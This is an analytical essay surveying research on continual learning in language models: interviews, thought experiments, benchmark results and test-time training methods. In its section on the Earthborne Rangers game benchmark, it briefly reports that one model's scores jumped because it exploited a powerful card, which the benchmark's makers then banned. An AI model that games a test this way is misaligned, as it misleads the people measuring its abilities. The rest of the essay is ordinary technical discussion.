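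Dario Amodei has moved in the same direction. In 2025 he said continual learning was probably easier than it seemed. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said general AI might not need it. He argued that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning adds something like human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway.

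Patel, the interviewer, asked when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning the show's audience and its host's taste. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. The model would study past episodes, past edits and viewers' reactions, and ask the staff questions. Amodei's best evidence was from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, while a model reads it into the context window, and he rarely hears users complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Both points can be true. In-context learning may be enough when what a worker has to learn is already recorded, but the host's taste is recorded only as far as past edits reveal it.

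Amodei relies on longer context windows to handle longer experience, and he considers this an engineering problem, not a research problem. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also treats very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, and puts their recent growth at 30 times a year. Available windows have not grown that fast. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two million tokens in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 offered one million in 2026. At 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens last about a month, and 500 working days would need 15 million. The keys and values for 15 million tokens would fill about two terabytes for each user, even in a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B. Patel added that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei suggested that this happens when a developer trains a model on short texts and then runs it on long ones.

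In another interview that month, with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei also wondered whether one way to make AI safe might be to keep it from learning continually. That policy would be realistic only if frozen models with good notes could do most of the valuable work. So far, the dedicated memory systems don't clearly justify their complexity, and plain in-context learning ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

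### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that this approach confuses information with knowledge. In his view, notes can keep track of facts but can't give a person the new ways of thinking that come from years of learning. He argued that no notepad could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He supported this with a thought experiment.

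Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. After training, the developer puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window, lets the model write unlimited notes, and asks it hard questions whose answers aren't stated directly in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, for reasons that build on one another.

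Concepts in linear algebra are explained in terms of each other. To understand an eigenvector, a student must already understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. For a beginner, a textbook sentence about row operations therefore connects one unknown thing to another.

A model that has these concepts in its weights can use them at once. Without them, it has to work them out from the text whenever it computes a token, and the number of steps it can take in a row is limited. Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the output of layer $\ell$ at token $t$. It depends only on the outputs of the layer below:

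$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Information can flow from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. A longer textbook adds tokens but no layers. If getting from "matrix" to "eigenvector" takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model can't do it in one forward pass (one run through all the layers).

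Byrnes argues that the notepad doesn't help because notes are just more text. The next forward pass starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so the model has to process its own notes from scratch, just as it does the books. A human student changes as she reads, and after some weeks she easily understands sentences that once meant nothing to her. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they would save her little time, because a textbook is already much like such notes.

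Byrnes aims the argument at long contexts and notes. He would count a loop that keeps training the weights as a real continual learning algorithm, though he doubts that language models could teach themselves new concepts that way. He doesn't conclude here that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he forecasts a new paradigm for other reasons.

### What written text can carry forward

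A commenter named Alex agreed that today's models would fail the test but disputed the reason. When a model writes, it feeds the result of its last layer back into its first, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can perform up to $T \times L$ steps in a row. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,000 steps. But a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state behind it may consist of thousands of numbers.

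Alex proposed that the model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation that its own early layers can absorb quickly. The stored keys and values at the end of that explanation would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could get a newcomer to understand eigenvectors in one pass. Alex replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, to try several of them, and to notice when it has misunderstood and look elsewhere. The process might be messy and inefficient, Alex said, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. Alex admitted being slightly less confident of this than at the start of the exchange.

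A model can reuse results it has written down. Once it has noted that a matrix has the eigenvalues 3 and 1, it does not need to derive them again. It is harder to write down the knowledge that lets a mathematician recognize ranking web pages as an eigenvector problem, because a note can list only the clues its author thought of. Byrnes's argument is about this second kind of knowledge. It is not a proof, because nobody has measured how many layers a new concept takes up or how many steps a good definition saves.

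Alex's other reply addresses the first premise more directly. AI research may not need a new field as deep as linear algebra. Models already know the well-developed concepts of statistics, computer science and machine learning from training, and many useful discoveries remain that would extend those concepts only slightly. In that case, a frozen model could automate much of the research even if Byrnes is right about the textbooks.

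A commenter called mishka questioned whether the dispute was about continual learning. If frozen models truly understand what they learned in training, what remains is the ordinary problem of adding new knowledge without losing the old. If they don't, better methods of updating them won't help, and the missing ingredient is something more basic.

### Experiments close to the test

Another commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered evidence that a frozen model can learn how to learn. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* describes a model trained to imitate the recorded progress of a second program that was learning simulated control tasks. With its weights fixed, the imitator improved faster than the program it had copied. Byrnes asked whether it ever did better than the best performance in its training data. A player who has watched a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak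 point will beat the monster quickly, without having learned how to learn. The commenter agreed that the graph in question didn't settle this, but still saw some evidence in the imitator's performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Models trained only on old text come closer to Byrnes's test. Talkie, which has 13 billion weights, learned from English text published before 1931, so its training data contained no computer programs. Its developers put a few Python functions in its context window and asked it to write others. It wrote some very simple ones correctly, mostly single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It did far worse than a comparable model trained on web text, but larger models trained on old text did better than smaller ones.

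Byrnes can cite how little Talkie achieved, while Alex can cite the improvement with size. Talkie is a small model by current standards, and it had only a handful of examples to learn from, rather than textbooks and weeks of note-taking. The test also needs a control that neither side has proposed, a second copy of the model whose weights are trained on the same books. If that copy also failed, the frozen weights would not be the cause.

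### New mathematics from language models

Byrnes supported his March 2026 prediction by observing that language models, despite their success in mathematics, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. The record has changed since then. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann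 Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof shows that a model can carry out very long chains of reasoning despite a limit on what it can do in one forward pass. Even at one token a line, 17 million lines would be 17 times as long as Claude Fable 5's context window. Each proved statement became a piece of text that later steps could rely on without repeating the work behind it, much as Alex described, and Lean guaranteed that the pieces were sound. Byrnes had already objected to comparing an earlier system built on Lean with human mathematicians, because people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. Most other work has no equivalent of Lean, so errors in an agent's notes can go unnoticed and spread.

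A computer check can't show whether the proof contains a new conceptual frame. Major results don't always need one. In 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). A counterexample can also settle a famous conjecture without giving mathematicians a new way to think. But the solution to a problem that specialists had failed to solve for more than 160 years is more likely than most to contain new ideas. Mathematicians will need to study this proof to determine whether Byrnes's observation from March still holds.

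The proof is weak evidence either way about learning after release. The thought experiment requires withholding the concepts a model needs, but Claude had learned a great deal of number theory in training. The proof does make it less plausible that a system must learn as people do before it can contribute to research at the highest level, and to that extent it supports Lambert and Amodei against the first premise. It is little evidence about the video editor, whose work has no checker and whose most important lessons nobody has written down. Finding a proof also doesn't change a released model's weights, so the model would start the next problem with the same weights and whatever it could find in its files, whereas a mathematician would have gained intuition from working through the proof.

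## Whether the tests measure the missing ability

The second premise is that the papers make progress on continual learning specifically. Most papers on test-time training measured how well a model predicts the rest of a text, but the user with the museum's grant application needs a model that still gives the right founding year next week. *Beyond Perplexity*, by Song and colleagues, examines how far results on prediction support claims about this kind of retention.

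### Three levels of evidence

Perplexity measures prediction error from the probabilities a model gave to the $N$ tokens that really came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss, so the two always rise and fall together. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

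Perplexity can fall without any lasting gain in knowledge. The next paragraph of a document usually shares its subject, names and vocabulary with the last one. A gradient step on the last paragraph therefore makes the next easier to predict, even if the model couldn't answer a question about either. Song and colleagues sort the evidence for learning into three levels:

- **Stream adaptation.** After an update, the model predicts nearby text better, handles a long document better or earns more reward on the same task.
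- **Bridge evidence.** The model has stored or compressed information in its internal state, but nobody has tested whether it can use a single remark from a user later on.
- **Deployment-time learning.** A fact, preference or correction that the model met once changes its later behaviour when the original text is gone. The change should survive delay and rewording, give way to newer information and leave unrelated answers alone.

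*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for agents that keep notes. A gain has to persist after a delay and despite interference, remain open to revision, and carry over to new cases.

Song and colleagues then graded 24 papers available by April 2026, 18 of which presented methods. Ten of these, including TTT layers, LaCT and In-Place TTT, had evidence of stream adaptation, in some cases bordering on the second level. The other eight, including SEAL and TTT-Discover, had bridge evidence. No method reached the third level. The remaining six papers were benchmarks that test third-level behaviour without showing that any method of updating weights can pass. One author did all the grading and marked eight papers as borderline, but regrading those would not move any of them to the third level.

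The audit covers only part of the field. It excluded Titans and ATLAS because they are model designs, and it did not grade nested learning, sparse memory fine-tuning or Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation. Self-distillation comes closer to the third level, but its models trained at length on new facts, not on a single remark.

Song and colleagues object to other writers later citing a lower loss as evidence that a model remembers its users, though they do not accuse the audited papers themselves of claiming too much. Anyone who counts papers on test-time training as steps towards continual learning makes the same mistake as those writers.

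### A likelier answer that the model never gives

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. The researchers invented access codes, such as "lixume-235" for the novari archive, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on one sentence about each code. Each update was a single gradient step on a LoRA adapter. The researchers then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, with a reworded question, and after a delay.

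The update worked by the usual measures. The loss on the training sentence fell by 1.0 to 1.2, and the loss on the correct answer to a direct question fell by 0.5 to 0.7, which multiplies a probability by 1.7 to 2. But none of the three models gave a correct code in 48 attempts at each kind of question.

This can happen because a model normally gives its most likely answer, and an answer can become much more likely without becoming the most likely. Suppose the correct year is 1916, and a model gives it a probability of 5% and gives 1961 a probability of 70%. After an update, the probabilities are 15% and 60%. The correct year is now three times as likely, and its loss has fallen by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, but the model still answers 1961.

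Longer answers add a second difficulty. When a program computes the loss on "lixume-235", it scores each token given the correct earlier tokens. In free use, the model has to produce the beginning itself, and if it starts wrongly, it never reaches the part it has learned. For one of the invented codes, the loss fell from 5.29 to 4.70, a rise in probability from 0.5% to 0.9%, but the model answered "1234567890".

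More training did produce recall, but with a major drawback. The table shows the smallest model after 1, 4 and 16 gradient steps on a fact.

| Gradient steps | Correct codes, direct question | Correct codes, reworded question | Unrelated answers left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

The one-step update also failed on corrections. In all 72 cases where a second sentence replaced an old code with a new one, the update produced neither code. A memory that deleted the old sentence and put the new one into the context window gave only the new code in 68 cases and both codes in the other four.

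Notes also have weaknesses. A simple keyword search found the right sentence every time when the question used the same words as the sentence. When the researchers reworded the stored sentences and added similar decoys, a decoy ranked first in all 48 searches, although the right sentence was nearly always in the top three. When both an old sentence and its corrected version were stored, the search ranked the old one first all 24 times.

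The experiment applied the simplest possible update to fairly small models and tested none of the methods designed to prevent damage, such as sparse memory fine-tuning. It therefore doesn't rule out storing a single remark safely in a model's weights, but it shows that a lower loss is not evidence of safe storage.

### Continual Learning Bench

Snorkel AI and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a direct test in June 2026. Continual Learning Bench has six sequences of related tasks, with 301 tasks in all. (A benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University has almost the same name, but Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes it as a test of learning from the context window alone.)

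Each sequence of tasks in Continual Learning Bench has a hidden structure that recurs from task to task. A model can't know this structure from its training but can learn it from feedback. Chaining together questions from existing benchmarks would not have worked, because solving one rarely helps with the next. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

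A strong model could score well on this without learning anything. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with everything it has accumulated and once with a reset before every task. The gain is the difference between the two rewards as a share of the room for improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{reset}}}$$

If an agent saves 20% of its queries when it starts afresh each time and 50% when it keeps its history, and the maximum is 100%, the gain is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%.

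In late November 2026 the public leaderboard still listed the 12 systems from June. The table shows most of their gains, in percent, grouped by model. "Full history" keeps everything so far in the context window. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise long sessions.

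| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1 | 18.2 | Claude Code 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 15.6 | Mem0 22.4, Codex 12.0, ACE 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 8.1 | – |

The paper's conclusion that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems is less certain than the ranking suggests. Mem0 did at least as well as the full history with the same model, and the notepad helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the differences in score fall within June's margins of error, which were between 2.5 and 9 points. ACE is the clearest disappointment, because it had the second-lowest gain in June's results for GPT-5.4 and cost the most of any system, about $63 a run.

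A gain of 24% is real learning, but it is uneven. The top system improved clearly at forecasting furniture sales and mapping radio transmitters, but gained almost nothing at poker, fixing a shared codebase or combining medical studies. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes some of the failures. In the sales task, a model learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it, learned that the new one was too low, and went back to the first, having lost track of the earlier feedback. In the medical task, a model with a notepad wrongly dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to another study.

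These scores have no human baseline yet, so we can't tell how far 24% is from an employee's rate of learning. The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours a system that keeps everything. Asawa accepts this criticism and plans longer ones. None of the 12 systems changes its weights, so the benchmark provides no evidence about most of the methods in the papers the second premise concerns.

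### What a sequence of tasks has to contain

A low gain can mean that a system learns badly or that the tasks gave it nothing to learn. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by controlling the order and content of the tasks. In its compositional sequences, an agent can reuse part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task. For example, it might write a date-reading function in one task and need it inside a larger program three tasks later. The naive sequences don't guarantee that earlier work will be reusable.

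Shu and colleagues compared several agent memory designs on coding, online research and language problems. One was their own MemProbe, which stores raw interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that look unreliable. The controlled sequences distinguished good designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive sequences, which hardly did so. Some earlier reports that memory systems perform equally well may therefore come from tests that could not detect a difference. AgentCL also comes closer than most tests to measuring Lampinen's cumulative learning, because it rewards building on earlier work as well as remembering it.

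Other tests change the subject partway through. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash training tasks in blocks of 50 without telling it when a new block began. The weights stayed frozen, and three methods updated the agent's prompt, notes or surrounding code. Accuracy, averaged over four sequences, was 1.4 to 3.7 points higher at the end than at the start.

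Changes within individual sequences were much larger than these small averages. In one sequence, the first block required the agent to ask users for missing details, and the second supplied every detail and penalised needless questions. GEPA raised accuracy on the first kind of task by 15.5 points during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained by the end of the second, because GEPA had rewritten the single prompt used for both. A method that retrieved individual memories kept 4.5 points of its 12.5-point gain. It failed because it retrieved memories of requests that looked similar but needed the opposite treatment.

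This resembles the forgetting McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989, with a shared prompt in place of shared weights. Keeping lessons as text doesn't prevent new ones from overwriting old ones. Separating the lessons may help. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds. The same skills could improve or harm overall performance, depending only on whether the system offered them for every task or just for the family of tasks they came from.

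### Different methods for different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the broadest comparison because it runs the same tests on methods that change weights and methods that change text. It applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two rewrite prompts or notes (GEPA and ACE), two use supervised training (ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation), two use reinforcement learning (GRPO, a standard method, and SDPO, which also uses self-distillation), and two compress context (Cartridges and In-Place TTT).

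Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, with $i = 0$ for the untrained model. With $K$ stages, backward and forward transfer are

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k})$$

A negative BWT means later training damaged earlier skills, while a positive FWT means earlier stages helped with a stage the model had not trained on yet. The paper tested the methods on four kinds of change, though the last test included only ACE and ordinary fine-tuning.

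| Kind of change | Test | What did well | What did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fields | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | GEPA and ACE lost what they had gained |
| Revised facts | Four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia | GRPO | Self-distillation and SDPO damaged unchanged facts |
| Slow, noisy trends | Share prices after company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation, SDPO and Cartridges | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
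| Effects of the agent's own actions | Chains of up to ten steps in an email program | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning | Both did poorly on long chains |

GEPA's results show why one test is not enough. Its accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40% while it trained on them, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. On the Wikipedia revisions, GEPA learned more new facts than any other method, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned fewer new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell less. Even GEPA's best score on the revised facts was only 0.24 out of 1, so every method failed to learn most of them.

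Self-distillation did worse in this comparison than Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Their teacher had the new information in its context window. Here the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which did not have the revised fact and so pulled the student back towards the old one. That change, rather than Shenfeld and colleagues' original method, may explain the poor result on Wikipedia revisions. In-Place TTT was also at a disadvantage, because it resets after every input.

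The email test is the closest to ordinary work. In a typical chain, the model had to create a label, rename it and apply it to a message, so each step depended on the one before. ACE's notes raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model went from no successes to 40.0%, but by training on a stronger model's successful runs, which is closer to ordinary training than to learning on the job.

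The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability and that prompt methods alone are not enough for most kinds of change. The first conclusion is well supported because the ranking of methods changed from test to test. The second depends on a model that is small by current standards and answered without reasoning first. Larger models use notes better, so the shortfall of prompt methods might shrink or disappear for them.

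### A score of zero

A different objection is that continual learning has not progressed at all. In a 2025 blog post, *Continual Learning*, Henning argues that nobody can therefore forecast when general AI will arrive, because continual learning is an essential part of it. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in language and reasoning, but Henning thinks the score for long-term memory and continual learning is still zero, which leaves them no trend to extrapolate.

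The figure comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines general AI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted components, following a long-established model of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but the score for storing long-term memories was effectively zero. Henning adds that even a good score would not prove that a system has the missing ability, since it can store experiences without learning from them.

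Two scores of zero are weak evidence that the underlying ability has not changed. In Song and colleagues' experiment, recall was zero after one gradient step, zero after four and 73% after sixteen, but the correct answers had already become more likely after the first step. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored released models, which did not include the methods researchers were testing on small models. Henning's argument is still sound as a warning about forecasts, because a change too small to affect the score may never lead to useful recall.

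Later scores on the same scale would help, but in August 2026 the official page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Continual Learning Bench provides no trend either, because its leaderboard has had no new models since June.

The best candidate for showing a trend is a test that uses a board game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure exploration game, repeatedly while keeping notes. A playthrough has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the standard test, a model plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two results. To isolate learning, Epoch subtracts the model's score from a separate test in which it plays only twice, with no practice beforehand.

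In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of learning, with learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October the scores had risen. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. Henning had said this kind of movement was missing.

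The trend is short and comes from a single game. Epoch changed the instructions and other settings between July and October, and the figure of five comes from one of several settings. High scores can also come from something other than gradual learning. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped because it found how to exploit one powerful card, which Epoch then banned. An outside audit in July found that models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, though Epoch has since seen stronger models take better notes. All of the improvement comes from notes and summaries, so it answers Henning's argument only for learning through text, not through weights.

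### Which parts show measured progress

Learning within a session has the strongest record. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, let models work on 134 tasks for 12 hours each. Average performance followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the performance level the model approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it needs to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve. With the values for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93), performance rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. Some of that gain comes from having more time to work, and the curve doesn't extend past the end of the task.

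Gains are smaller when models carry lessons into later tasks as text, which Continual Learning Bench and Epoch's game measure against a fresh start. Models also retain more after their weights are changed, as Lin and colleagues' sparse method shows, but mostly in tests of small models and on material selected by researchers. These are parts of continual learning as defined here, so the second premise is true of some of the papers.

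Most work on test-time training reports results only for the text at hand. No one in these tests has shown a model that takes a single correction into its weights, keeps it for later sessions, replaces it when it goes out of date and leaves everything else intact. Models still replace old facts poorly, even with hundreds of examples to train on. Lampinen and Byrnes consider cumulative learning the most important part of the missing ability, but it has only just become measurable, with sequences like AgentCL's.

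## Whether the gains add up and reach deployed models

The third premise is that the gains in these papers add up. For that to be true, later methods have to build on earlier ones and beat them on the same test, methods that fix different faults have to work together in one model, and the gains have to hold in models much larger than most researchers can afford to train.

### Lineage and scale

The papers build on one another. Titans added momentum and decay to the inner loop of TTT layers, and ATLAS, Hope, *TNT* (2025) and *Titan-Llama* (2026) all started from Titans. TNT is a two-stage training method tested on models with 150 million weights. Titan-Llama adds neural memories to the first four layers of a small released Llama model and trains only the new parts. *Select-TTT* and TTT-NTP both modify In-Place TTT.

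The table covers the main methods that use fast weights. "Added" means further training of a model that somebody had already released.

| Method | Date | Largest model (weights) | Training tokens | Extends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | July 2024 | 1.3 billion | – | Fast weights, linear attention |
| Titans | December 2024 | 760 million | 30 billion | TTT layers |
| LaCT | May 2025 | 3 billion | 60 billion | TTT layers |
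| ATLAS | May 2025 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | Titans |
| Hope | November 2025 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | Titans |
| Hope's memory levels in Llama | November 2025 | 8 billion | 15 billion added | Hope |
| TTT-E2E | December 2025 | 3 billion | 164 billion | TTT layers, LaCT |
| In-Place TTT, from scratch | April 2026 | 4 billion | 120 billion | TTT layers, LaCT |
| In-Place TTT in Qwen3 | April 2026 | 14 billion | about 35 billion added | TTT layers, LaCT |
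| Titan-Llama | October 2026 | 1 billion | 1 billion added | Titans |

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times its number of training tokens. By that measure, the largest training run from scratch grew about 22-fold in the year between Titans and TTT-E2E. In-Place TTT's run four months later used about as much computation as TTT-E2E's. The larger models were made by converting released ones, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. Even so, the largest model in the table has about a seventieth of the trillion weights that Paxton assumed for Gemini 3 Pro.

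Fine-tuning methods don't fit this table because they start from released models and train briefly. Their chains of one method building on another are shorter. Sparse memory fine-tuning built on Meta's memory layers, and the sleep phase combined Hope's memory levels with SEAL.

### Later methods against earlier ones

TTT-E2E is the clearest example of one method developing from another, because Tandon and colleagues started with the kind of memory LaCT uses, changed it step by step, and measured the loss after each change. All the models had 760 million weights.

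| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Window attention only | 2.827 |
| With a key-value memory | 2.818 |
| Simpler way of reading the memory | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss replaces the key-value loss | 2.806 |
| Fewer but larger memories (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 |

Tandon and colleagues treat differences of 0.001 as noise. The last step still mattered because it made the memory five times as large and halved the time needed to read a text. Over this short series of steps, one idea, the change of loss function, supplied about 60% of the total improvement of 0.022, and the key-value memory supplied about 40%. The improvement is small and concerns only prediction.

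Feng and colleagues also trained models with 500 million and 1.5 billion weights from scratch, and In-Place TTT predicted text better than earlier methods (LaCT, DeltaNet and plain window attention) at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared their 4-billion-weight models only with versions that lacked fast weights. On RULER's retrieval tasks at 8,000 tokens, a model with window attention scored 9.9%, and adding In-Place TTT raised this to 26.8%. A model with full attention and no fast weights scored 38.1%, so In-Place TTT recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by using the shorter window.

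Readers can't add up the improvements each paper reports over its own baseline, because researchers seldom run the two main families of methods on the same test. Tandon and colleagues regarded Titans and nested learning as similar to the key-value memory they had already included, and did not run either separately. Feng and colleagues did not compare In-Place TTT with TTT-E2E. Independent tests have also produced less favourable results than the original papers, as with the Titans rebuild and Ouyang and colleagues' rerun of In-Place TTT.

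### Combined gains

If methods A and B raise a score by $g_A$ and $g_B$ separately, their gains add fully when the two together raise it by

$$g_{AB} = g_A + g_B$$

In Feng and colleagues' results on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the gains from two methods only partly add up. At 64,000 tokens, rescaling the position encoding alone gained 13.4 points and In-Place TTT alone gained 2.7. Together they gained 14.6, less than the sum of 16.1. In-Place TTT therefore added 1.2 points on top of rescaling, less than half of what it gained alone, probably because both methods partly fix the same weakness on long texts.

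TTT-E2E did better in a similar check. Its advantage changed little as Tandon and colleagues widened the attention window, and it remained even when the window covered the whole text, so the fast weights were doing something besides making up for missing attention. The sleep phase is a more ambitious combination, but it did only slightly better than SEAL alone.

### Gains at larger scale

Tandon and colleagues trained TTT-E2E at five sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion weights. Its lead over full attention shrank at first as they used more computing power, then held fairly steady beyond around 760 million weights or 48 billion training tokens. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, followed the same pattern. A slight decline with model size remained, which Tandon and colleagues expect to disappear in larger models.

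Transformers seem to do badly when they get too little training, so some of the early lead may reflect a weak comparison. Experiments on models with 150 million weights, such as TNT's, are in the range where this problem is worst. The training data also mattered, since the lead kept shrinking slightly with more training tokens on an older dataset but not on newer ones.

In the nested learning paper, Behrouz and colleagues say they don't expect matrix memories to outperform attention as models and data grow. Their reason is theoretical: they regard attention as an exact solution to the problem that a matrix memory solves approximately. Deeper memories, or memories that update at several speeds, might outperform attention, but the evidence still comes from models with a few billion weights. Tandon and colleagues forecast that their trend will hold in a commercial training run, but this is an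 extrapolation.

### Delta-rule layers in released models

One close relative of test-time training has reached much larger models. The earlier two-weight example used an error-correcting write called the delta rule. DeltaNet applies this rule to a matrix, and a TTT layer whose memory is a single matrix reduces to DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet adds decay, as Titans does.

Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next. Its later Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series combine it with ordinary attention, according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B, which has 48 billion weights, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in 20 of its 27 layers, according to *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents a model from November 2026 that has 80 billion weights and three KDA layers for every layer of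 full attention.

Gated DeltaNet and KDA share an update rule:

$$S_t = D_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \big(v_t - (D_t S_{t-1})^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

$S$ is the memory matrix, $\beta_t$ is the size of the write, and $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries set how much of each row of $S$ is kept. In Gated DeltaNet these entries are all equal, so halving a memory of $(2, 3)$ before the next write gives $(1, 1.5)$. KDA gives each row its own entry, so it can halve the first number and keep the second, giving $(1, 3)$. The AliceAI developers tried both in models with 5 to 15 billion weights. KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

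The third premise holds up well here. The delta rule, the decay and the separate decay for each row came one after another. The separate decay beat its predecessor on the same tests, and developers put it into a model several times larger than any in the table.

These layers reduce the hardware memory needed for long contexts because their matrices have a fixed size. In the Llama model from the cartridges example, the keys and values for 128,000 tokens take up about 17 gigabytes. If only a quarter of the layers had to store them, they would take up about 4 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the matrices. But the matrices start afresh with each new text, and the weights that fill and read them stay fixed after release.

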